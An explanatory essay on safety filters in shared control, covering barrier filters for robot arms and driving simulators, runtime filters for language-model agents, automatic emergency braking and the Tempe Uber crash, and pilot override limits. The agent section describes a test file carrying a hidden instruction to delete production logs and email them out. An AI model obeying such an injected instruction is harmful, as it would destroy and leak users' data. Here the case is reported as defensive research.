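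A filter placed after the blend rejects the zero-degree command. If the human's weight is 0.6, the blend is 2 degrees left, and the nearest safe command is 6 degrees left. If the weights are equal, 6 degrees left and 6 degrees right are equally close, so the engineer has to supply a tie-breaking rule.

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one because the set of safe commands has a gap in the middle, and the average of two commands on opposite sides can fall into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. It shows that weighted averaging is justified only if the probability distributions for the human's intention and the machine's plan each have a single peak. Someone facing an obstacle may be equally willing to pass on either side, which gives two peaks. The paper also proves that averaging is in general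 not the best way to combine safety and efficiency with agreement between the human and the machine.

Some engineers deliberately filter only the machine's commands. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) simulates a pilot and an assistance system acting together, with a barrier filter that changes only the assistance system's input. The simulations included several faults in the assistance, one of which reversed the sign of its commands. The filter reduced the larger fault signals almost to nothing and moderated the reversed commands. It also kept the pilot's workload close to that of flying unaided, because a pilot can lose awareness of the situation when assistance takes over too much of the work. This design protects the pilot from the machine's faults but does not correct the pilot's own mistakes.

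### A robot arm with one filter and three kinds of source

In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) built a filter, BarrierIK, for a remotely operated robot arm. It runs after a person's input has been blended with a planner's. The person uses a hand controller to show where the gripper should go, and the planner proposes its own target. The software averages the two targets, giving the planner's less weight the further apart they are. BarrierIK then computes joint angles that bring the gripper close to the averaged target, subject to a barrier condition on the distance between the arm and each obstacle.

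The researchers compared BarrierIK with two other solvers for joint angles. The plain solver ignored obstacles. The penalty solver penalized closeness to an obstacle but could trade that penalty against following the target accurately, a tradeoff that a barrier condition is supposed to rule out.

In the first tests, all three solvers followed a preset path in simulation, 40 times in each of two scenes, with no person and no blending. In one scene, the arm reached through the openings of a shelf along a path designed to graze the frame. It averaged 44.1 collisions under the plain solver, 19.3 under the penalty solver and 16.8 under BarrierIK. In the other scene, three cylinders moved slowly around the gripper, and the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1. BarrierIK averaged half a collision more than the penalty solver in this second scene, but results varied so much between runs that the difference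 means little. In both scenes, BarrierIK's collisions were shorter and shallower than the penalty solver's.

A filter with a real guarantee would have allowed no collisions. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to discrete steps and a solver that only approximately meets the barrier condition. The filter also didn't account for the speed of moving obstacles, and it made the arm's movements rougher. With moving obstacles, average joint jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, was 62% higher than with the penalty solver.

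Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket among obstacles. Each made five attempts with each of the three solvers, with and without the planner's help. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes or involved more than five collisions. Success rates were around 80% in most of the six conditions. With the plain solver and the penalty solver, the planner's help increased collisions, which is consistent with the steering example. BarrierIK reduced collisions when the planner was helping, but people had the fewest collisions when they used BarrierIK without the planner.

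With only ten participants, the study supports few firm conclusions. Neither the differences in workload ratings nor BarrierIK's apparent advantage in success rate was statistically significant, and Guler and colleagues treat the collision counts as trends. One group of participants preferred no assistance of any kind, and the other preferred the planner with BarrierIK. Still, the same filter ran on a machine's commands, a person's commands and a mixture of both without requiring information about their source.

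### Eighty-three drivers on a simulated circuit

In the largest test with people, Oh and colleagues compared a barrier filter with a last-resort filter in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a Mazda, whose slower pace encouraged them to overtake. Twenty-nine people had the barrier filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. The three groups had similar driving experience on average.

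Everyone drove without assistance for five minutes, then for ten minutes with their group's filter or none, and then without assistance for another five. Before the ten-minute session, all participants were told they might receive AI assistance, so that the groups would not differ in whether they expected help. Arrows on the screen showed how the filter was changing the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

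Both filters estimated Q with the same neural network. It had trained for more than three weeks on the same circuit, with programs that drove the car into dangerous situations on purpose. It received 133 measurements, such as speed, tyre slip and the distance to the edge of the track, and had no model of what human drivers intend.

Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall. They also did slightly better than drivers with the last-resort filter, but that difference was not statistically significant.

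The groups did not differ significantly in collisions with the Mazda. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had not trained the network against an opponent that tries to cause a crash, and many participants overtook so fast that they missed the Mazda and ended up off the track, which reduced collisions among unassisted drivers. The study gives much stronger evidence that the filter helps drivers stay on the road than that it helps them avoid other cars.

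The barrier filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%, but it made smaller changes, with a mean size of 0.184 against 0.305. The size combines the changes to steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Despite the more frequent interventions, drivers with the barrier filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than drivers with no filter. They were also more satisfied than either other group.

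Participants rated driving with the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than driving without one, but this result deserves little weight. The study asked about each quality twice, with one positively worded question and one negatively worded question, and the two answers about predictability hardly agreed (a consistency score of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

Assisted drivers may have come to rely too much on the filter. Unassisted drivers' lap times kept improving over the three sessions, while both assisted groups became slower again when they lost the filter. The pattern was not statistically significant, and ten minutes with a filter is too short to show much about the effects of driving with one for years.

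Oh and colleagues also ran the barrier filter on a program that drove in place of the participants, for ten minutes at each of ten values of γ. As γ rose, the ride became smoother but the filter changed more of the program's commands, and a value of 0.7 balanced the two well. The filter needed no adjustment when the program replaced people. These runs measured smoothness and the size of the corrections, but not whether the filter kept both kinds of driver equally safe.

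In theory, the filter should search every possible command for the acceptable one closest to the driver's. When Oh and colleagues tried this, the safety results were unsatisfactory because the network sometimes overrated a command, so they had the filter try 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the fallback's instead. The near-zero failure rate is therefore an empirical result from one circuit in ideal weather, and the proof alone doesn't explain it.

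### Filters for language-model agents

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that engineers already put between a language model and a robot's motors to adjust or override the model's commands before the robot moves. The failures these filters prevent are still physical. An agent that sends email or edits files has no distance to an obstacle for a filter to measure, and its commands may cause harm long after it issues them. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed extending filters to conversation. In its example, an AI assistant is about to mention a bowl, and the filter changes the sentence to specify a microwave-safe one. Such a filter would have to predict what a person will do with the advice.

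In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tried this by defining failure by outcomes, not the wording of the model's output. They trained a small language model to estimate Q from text and supply a safer command when the estimate was too low. In one test, set in a simulated shop, the agent had to get a shopping cart below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout.

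The safety value works the same way for money as for distance. Suppose the cart holds $90 of goods, and the five most expensive items cost $60 together, with the cheapest of the five costing $8. The best response is to remove those five, which leaves $30 in the cart, so V is $20. If the agent instead wastes one removal on a $2 item, the lowest total it can then reach is $36, and V falls to $14. A filter that checked only the current total would not detect that the agent had moved closer to failure, because the total went down.

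The trained filter succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded with seven, with no special training. Eight carts are too few to tell these results apart with confidence.

In the larger driving test, agents received a text description of a road with obstacles and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. When the filter's own fallback drove, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The figure was 85.2% for a comparable filter with access to the exact positions, and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and only instructions to act as a filter. The first filter tended to underestimate danger, recognising only 56% of the commands from which its own fallback could not recover.

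Pandya and colleagues also tested the usual kind of guardrail for language models, which detects danger and refuses to continue. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because a refusal ended the simulation. A real car keeps moving when its software refuses to steer, so refusing isn't a safe fallback.

In another version, a second language model played a driver, and the filter saw the driver's intended action but could only give advice. Advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver heeded only warnings that sounded urgent. The driver that heeded only urgent-sounding warnings still failed in most runs, even though another program gave the filter the correct action and the filter only had to present it persuasively. A filter that can only advise loses the guarantee, because the source of the command makes the final decision.

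Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, come closer to a guarantee for software, with a filter for agents that read, write, delete and send files. They reduce the state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder, may write there and has confirmation for the change. The value becomes a probability of harm, so lower is better:

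V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

Here k is the number of commands left, and P is the probability that command a leads from state s to state s′. The maximum is over all commands that the filter permits, so the result bounds the risk from any source, including one that is trying to do harm. The filter forbids commands until the risk from the start of the task is below a chosen limit. The fallback is a command that stops the task and hands it to a human.

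Nobody knows P exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from records of earlier tasks and assume the worst within the remaining uncertainty. In their file-system test, the records came from 4,000 runs of a well-behaved program and included none of the harmful sequences. A filter that treated the records as exact assigned those sequences zero probability and forbade nothing, and an adversary did harm every time. The cautious filter blocked commands with no track record if they could lead to harm, and it needed to forbid only 4.2% of the combinations of state and command.

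The filter was tested with a scripted program and with six versions of small open language models. In 30% of runs, on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe.

Blocking a command sometimes helped an agent complete its task. One model kept trying to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the command and let the model try again, the model often went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. But the smallest model, on its most predictable setting, kept repeating the forbidden command and never completed the task.

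Baheri and Wei explicitly assume that a file system responds to "delete" in the same way whoever issued it, provided that the filter's description of the command includes everything relevant, such as the folder. Their proof covers any rule for choosing the next command, so it would also cover a person at a keyboard, although they tested only programs. The filter would then block a user entitled to delete the logs just as it blocked the hidden instruction. If the human who takes over a stopped task can type commands that bypass the filter, the bound no longer applies after the handover.

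A safe fallback is easier to find in software than in driving, since an agent can usually stop without making things worse. The failure set is much harder to define. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that reports whether harm occurred, and few exist for office work. Baheri and Wei's method needs an engineer to choose the right yes-or-no facts, and its statistical check can reveal that a relevant fact is missing but can't confirm that the list is complete. For example, an assistant may use the same calendar command to cancel an important meeting as to cancel a routine call. To tell them apart, the filter would need a fact for whether the meeting is important, which often only the user knows.

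## Automatic emergency braking when control changes hands

About nine in ten new cars in the United States already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a simple last-resort filter. Whether it works for both human and AI drivers depends on how engineers connect it to the other systems that can use the brakes.

### From sensing to braking

A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to an obstacle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. A common way to combine the two is the time to collision:

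TTC = d / v

Here d is the distance and v is the closing speed. If a car moving at 20 m/s is 30 m behind a lorry moving at 10 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision is 3 seconds.

Braking at a rate a from a closing speed v uses up v²/2a of the gap, so it has to start before the time to collision falls to v/2a. At 8 m/s², that is about 0.6 seconds for the lorry and 1.25 seconds for a stationary obstacle approached at 20 m/s. Doubling the closing speed doubles the time needed and quadruples the distance, so at high speed the sensors have to identify an obstacle from much further away.

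NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which makes AEB compulsory in the United States, describes a system that warns the driver, brakes if the driver doesn't, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

Like other safety filters, automatic emergency braking (AEB) does the same calculation whether a person, cruise control or a fully automated driving system is controlling the car. But an automated system can also brake, so the brakes may receive two commands at once. In 2018, Uber and Volvo dealt with this problem by switching AEB off.

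### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber employed an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

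According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 43 mph.

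Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². At that rate the SUV needed more than 26 m to stop, and it had about 22 m left. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. No alert sounded during that second. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

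The XC90 also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was on whenever a person drove the SUV and switched off automatically whenever Uber's system drove. This made it a source-dependent safeguard, and it was off for the riskier driver, the experimental software. A human driver on Mill Avenue that night would have had its protection.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crossing, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. When the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so it could avoid her without stopping.

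The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, although it was night and Uber's sensors had repeatedly misclassified Herzberg. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the car avoided her only if she kept walking. Video shows her looking towards the SUV about a second before the impact, and if she had hesitated then, the car might still have hit her. The SUV was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, and Volvo's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph.

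Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, produced better evidence on a test track. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the Tempe crash or at least made it less severe, which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supports.

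### Ranking two braking commands

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching the AEB off. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other. And Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize between braking commands if it received them from both Volvo's AEB and Uber's system.

Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking commands. Volvo's AEB now stayed on in both modes. Uber had also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

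The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber made its changes, including restoring the AEB, eleven months before those findings and more than four years before the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. It could restore the AEB without deciding how much the operator was to blame, because it was clear at once that the system had been off.

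The simplest way to rank two braking commands is to carry out the stronger one:

b = max(b₁, b₂)

If the driving system commands braking at 2 m/s² and automatic emergency braking (AEB) commands 9 m/s², the car brakes at 9. Averaging them would give 5.5 and might cause the crash that AEB is meant to prevent. The rule of applying the stronger command works the same whatever the source, because it compares only the strength of the commands.

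But braking harder isn't always safer. A car may be following closely behind, and a tyre braking at its limit has little grip left for steering. Uber's software had a plan to steer around Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before the crash, and full braking might have interfered with it. Under the simple rule, a false activation by either system would also overrule the other. Uber and Volvo made which system took priority depend on the circumstances.

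Engineers also have to decide whether the AEB or the driver's commands take priority. The dispute over George McGee's accelerator pedal is partly about how Tesla set that priority. Tempe showed that engineers have to design it in from the start. If the brakes can't handle commands from two systems, engineers have to switch one off, and the obvious way to choose is by who is driving.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

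The largest studies of AEB come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which eleven carmakers share data with NHTSA. Neither Tesla nor Volvo is a member. For PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), nine of the carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these records with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

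Police reports don't show how far each car had been driven, so a simple count of crashes would be misleading. Researchers get around this by comparing crashes that AEB should prevent with crashes that it shouldn't affect. For rear-end crashes, they compare how often a car hits the one in front with how often another car hits it from behind:

effectiveness = 1 − (S_E / C_E) / (S_U / C_U)

S is the number of crashes in which the car hit the one in front, and C is the number in which another car hit it from behind. The subscript E stands for cars equipped with AEB and U for unequipped cars. Suppose the equipped cars hit the car in front 500 times, and other cars hit them from behind 1,000 times. If both figures for the unequipped cars are 1,000, the effectiveness is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. PARTS also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

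The method assumes that AEB doesn't change a car's chance of being hit from behind. If sudden automatic braking caused more of those crashes, C_E would go up and the formula would overstate the benefit.

AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect by severity. The table gives the reduction in each type of crash, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

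| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: hitting the car in front | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring: leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

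For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because drivers often don't report the rest.

The result for rear-end crashes is strong because it is based on more than half a million crashes. The technology is also improving, with the reduction rising from 46% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The smaller effect on the most serious crashes may be due to very high speeds and impaired drivers, which AEB systems are not designed to handle. There were too few deaths for PARTS to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

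AEB does much less to protect people outside the car. It roughly halves rear-end crashes but reduces pedestrian crashes, which kill more people, by less than a tenth. According to NHTSA, 1,798 people died in 2019 in rear-end crashes in which the front of a car or light truck hit another vehicle, while the fronts of cars and light trucks killed 4,069 pedestrians.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates a larger reduction in pedestrian crashes than PARTS does, at 25 to 27%. This is well above the top of PARTS's confidence interval, so chance in PARTS's sample is unlikely to explain the gap. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, which may explain some of the difference. IIHS estimates a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, close to PARTS's estimate.

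PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which AEB might be failing. Cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. Cars with pedestrian AEB were overrepresented in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19. These patterns suggest where AEB may be weak, but they don't measure its effectiveness. But the injury study found that AEB was less effective for older drivers and in poor road conditions, which makes those two weaknesses more credible.

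All three studies recorded whether AEB was installed at the factory, but not whether it was switched on. The Tempe crash shows that a car can have factory-installed AEB and still drive without it. The studies also didn't record whether a person or a driver assistance system was controlling the car's speed before the crash. The 49% is therefore an average over every kind of driving, most of it presumably by people. It is good evidence that AEB protects against human mistakes, but it can't show that AEB works equally well when software is driving.

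### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes too

The evidence so far suggests that driver assistance doesn't prevent as many crashes as AEB, which makes a separate safeguard more important. In studies of Nissan and BMW cars published in 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found little evidence that partial automation (another name for Level 2 driver assistance) prevented crashes beyond what the cars' other safety features already did.

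The PARTS figures for lane centring fit this finding, though they measure something narrower. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, while lane keeping only corrects a car that is drifting out. Cars with lane warning and lane keeping but no centring had 5.3% fewer crashes in which they left the road, compared with 4.4% fewer for cars that also had centring. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so adding centring made no measurable difference.

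The 49% figure for AEB and the 4.4% figure for lane centring are not directly comparable. They concern different crashes, and leaving the road is more common on fast rural roads. AEB is also ready throughout a trip, while lane centring works only when the driver has turned it on. If lane centring prevented 22% of crashes in which a car leaves the road when it was on, but was on in only one in five of the situations that would have led to such a crash, the overall reduction would be 0.2 × 0.22, or 4.4%.

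The comparison can show the average effect of having each feature in the car, given how people actually use it. By that measure, the evidence for AEB is far stronger. The comparison can't show whether a driver is safer with partial automation on or off during a particular trip. For that, researchers would need to know when it was on, for how many miles, on which roads, and what the driver was doing. People may also pay less attention when the car steers for them, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

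Neither set of studies can test AEB as a backstop while driver assistance is on, which is the combination that matters most under shared control. A car with partial automation usually has AEB as well. If the car stops in time, a crash database won't include the event or show which of the two systems braked.

### The US standard

US carmakers adopted AEB voluntarily at first. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit a low-speed version to nearly all new cars by September 2022, and about 90% of the vehicles built that year had some form of AEB. But most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the promise didn't cover. In 2024 NHTSA therefore issued a binding standard, FMVSS 127, which applies to cars, vans, light trucks and small buses weighing up to 4,536 kg when loaded.

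The standard requires a car to warn its driver and brake automatically at any speed from 10 km/h to 145 km/h (90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, and from 10 km/h to 73 km/h (45 mph) for a pedestrian. The car has to avoid contact completely only in NHTSA's track tests, which run at lower speeds for vehicles ahead.

Some of those tests represent a driver who hasn't reacted at all, and others represent one who brakes too gently, so the system has to supply the rest of the braking. NHTSA's 2023 proposal required the car to avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h when the driver didn't brake and at up to 100 km/h when the driver did. The final rule kept most of the proposal and lists no change to these speeds. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 31 m to stop from 80 km/h and 48 m from 100 km/h.

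Pedestrian tests take place in darkness as well as daylight, because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Other tests check whether the car brakes when there is no danger. The car must also tell the driver if its AEB has a fault.

NHTSA banned any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, with an exception for law enforcement. It allows controls that switch AEB off as a side effect. Its example is a towing mode in a car whose manufacturer has decided that AEB can't work safely with a trailer attached.

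A button that starts an automated driving system has a purpose besides switching off the AEB, so that exception could be read to allow the arrangement in Uber's test car, where starting the automated system switched off the AEB. The accelerator has another purpose too, so the ban on off switches doesn't prevent a carmaker from letting the driver override emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

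The standard applies by vehicle type and weight, so a car isn't exempt just because software drives it. But its requirements assume a driver. An AEB system warns the driver and brakes "if the driver has not done so". The warning has no purpose in a car with nobody at the wheel, though the automatic braking is still useful if the main driving software fails to brake, as it did in Tempe.

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The cost is low because most cars already have the necessary sensors and need only better software.

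### The proposed delay

NHTSA initially proposed giving carmakers three years to meet most of the requirements, and the final rule gave them until September 2029. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers.

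NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the main reason for the extension, which is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for comments on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risk that cars will brake when there is no danger.

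The emphasis has changed since 2024, when NHTSA supported the rule with tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the vehicle or dummy, even at higher speeds than the agency's existing procedures required. The two sets of results are consistent, because a car can avoid a collision at speeds above the old test speeds and still fail at the new ones.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical, police and insurance groups, objected on the day of the announcement. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), its president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. She argued that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that such a wealthy industry should be able to meet the original deadline. She also found it "particularly confounding" that the government was speeding up the deployment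 of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking. She asked NHTSA not to weaken the rule's requirements while it reconsiders them.

The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because it includes systems that might fail the new tests. NHTSA is concerned about how well these systems work at high speed and in the dark. But better automatic emergency braking is most needed in those same conditions, since most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and current systems prevent few pedestrian crashes.

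Chase's comparison with autonomous vehicles is stronger. An autonomous vehicle needs to detect a pedestrian at night and brake in time, and NHTSA doubts that ordinary AEB can yet do this reliably. It may have better sensors, so the government's two positions can be consistent. But Uber's test car had lidar as well as cameras and radar, and it still failed to brake for Herzberg.

NHTSA expected many cars to meet the standard before the deadline, as manufacturers redesigned them, and some still will. Doubling its estimate of 362 lives saved a year therefore doesn't give the number of deaths the delay will cause. The remaining cars no longer have to meet the standard by the original deadline, and one sold without the better braking in 2030 may stay on the road for well over a decade.

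## False alarms, overrides and faults in the safeguard itself

A safeguard can cause a crash by braking for no reason or by acting on bad data. Designers therefore have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the safeguard intervenes, whether a person can override it, and what happens when it is faulty.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the safeguard does nothing, and L the size of the loss. An intervention prevents a share e of that harm and costs c, whether or not there was any danger. The expected loss is pL without the intervention and p(1 − e)L + c with it. Intervening is therefore better when

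p × e × L > c

Suppose a crash would cost $500,000, and hard braking would prevent 80% of that loss but cost $2,000 on average, mostly because the car behind might not stop in time. The car should brake whenever the probability of a crash is above 2,000 / (0.8 × 500,000), or 0.5%. If a lorry following closely raises the cost of braking to $40,000, the threshold rises to 10%.

A car set to brake at a 10% chance of a collision will brake unnecessarily nine times out of ten when the chance is exactly 10%. So a false activation, meaning an intervention when there was no danger, doesn't prove that the safeguard made a bad decision.

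The rule doesn't mention who issued the command, but the source may affect p, which is one argument for giving different sources different thresholds. The driver and the people behind bear most of c, while a pedestrian may bear most of L, so a driver who considers only the jolts and near misses will want a higher threshold than the pedestrian would.

Waiting makes the danger clearer but leaves less time to prevent the harm, so e falls. In the Tempe crash, Uber's one-second pause used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact.

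### Why a good detector still gives false alarms

A hypothetical car model meets 20 real emergencies in every million kilometres. Its emergency braking system responds to 19 of them and also brakes 10 times when nothing is wrong. The system catches 95% of the emergencies, but 10 of its 29 activations, or 34%, are false alarms.

This happens because emergencies are rare. Driving a million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h takes 20,000 hours. A system that checks the road ten times a second makes 720 million checks in that time, so ten false activations amount to one error in 72 million checks. Even this error rate produces half as many false activations as there are emergencies, because there is so much ordinary driving.

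Engineers can reduce false activations by raising the threshold. Suppose this halves them to 5, but the car then responds to only 17 emergencies. The false share falls to 5 in 22, or 23%, which looks like an improvement to the driver. But with the figures from the first example, the change saves 5 × $2,000 = $10,000 per million kilometres and gives up 2 × $400,000 = $800,000 of prevented harm, so it makes the road more dangerous.

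If false activations led more than about one driver in ten to turn the system off at the more sensitive setting, that setting would stop fewer crashes than the cautious one, since 90% of 19 is about 17. The US standard's ban on AEB off switches mostly removes this problem, but drivers who can't turn off a system they distrust may buy a different car or press the accelerator when it brakes.

### False braking in NHTSA's files

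In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 1.73 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords over complaints that they braked with nothing in their way. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints, six of which alleged a crash. By April 2024, after extending the investigation to newer models, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With reports from Honda and other sources added and duplicates removed, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries.

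Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system and its limitations. Many customers complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or told them the braking was normal. Honda may be right about some cars and the customers about others, because a fault that appears once in tens of thousands of kilometres is unlikely to appear on a dealer's test drive.

NHTSA has investigated sudden braking in several other vehicles. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star lorries. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into what drivers called phantom braking, in which Teslas slowed suddenly on cruise control or Autopilot. Automotive Report's *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of General Motors’ Cruise* reports that NHTSA closed its braking investigation into Cruise's driverless robotaxis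 after the company recalled all 1,194 of them.

| Vehicles | System that braked | Reports | Reports with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 31 |
| Freightliner and Western Star lorries | AEB | 347 | 24 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control or Autopilot | about 25,900 | 0 |
| Cruise robotaxis | Automated driving | 7,632 reports of hard braking | 10 |

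The table can't show which vehicle brakes falsely most often, because the files don't give the distance driven and people are more likely to report a crash than a jolt. It does suggest that false activations vary a great deal in severity. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. NHTSA found a low hazard but added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

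The lorries' maker, Daimler, told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the lorry by 5 mph, but one of the 347 reports involved a death. A rival braking system fitted to the same lorries had a significantly lower rate of claims. That suggests better engineering could avoid some false braking, unless the rival system also misses more real dangers, which the file doesn't cover.

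AEB probably prevents far more crashes than false braking causes. Suppose that without AEB, one in 1,000 of those 1.73 million Hondas would hit the car in front each year. At the average effectiveness PARTS found, AEB would prevent about 850 of these 1,730 crashes a year, compared with 47 reported crashes from false braking over several years. Many false-braking crashes surely go unreported, since a driver hit from behind may never contact NHTSA. But even if only one in ten was reported, AEB would still prevent more crashes than false braking causes.

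Track tests reveal little about how often false braking happens. The US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires false braking to add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. One test uses a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over holes. A car with ten false activations per million kilometres would go 100,000 km between them on average, so it could easily pass.

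### Who has the last word

Aircraft makers have argued for decades about whether a pilot should be able to overrule a safeguard. Airbus generally uses hard limits. In "normal law", the mode its flight computers use when their sensors are working, the pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or raise the nose far enough to stall, however hard they move the stick. Boeing has traditionally preferred soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel resists when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

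The argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot demand the aircraft's maximum performance without having to judge how far is safe. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the limits had allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall.

The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which damaged the tail, but everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented that manoeuvre. But a hard limit on banking might have stopped the roll that led to the dive, so the incident supports both designs.

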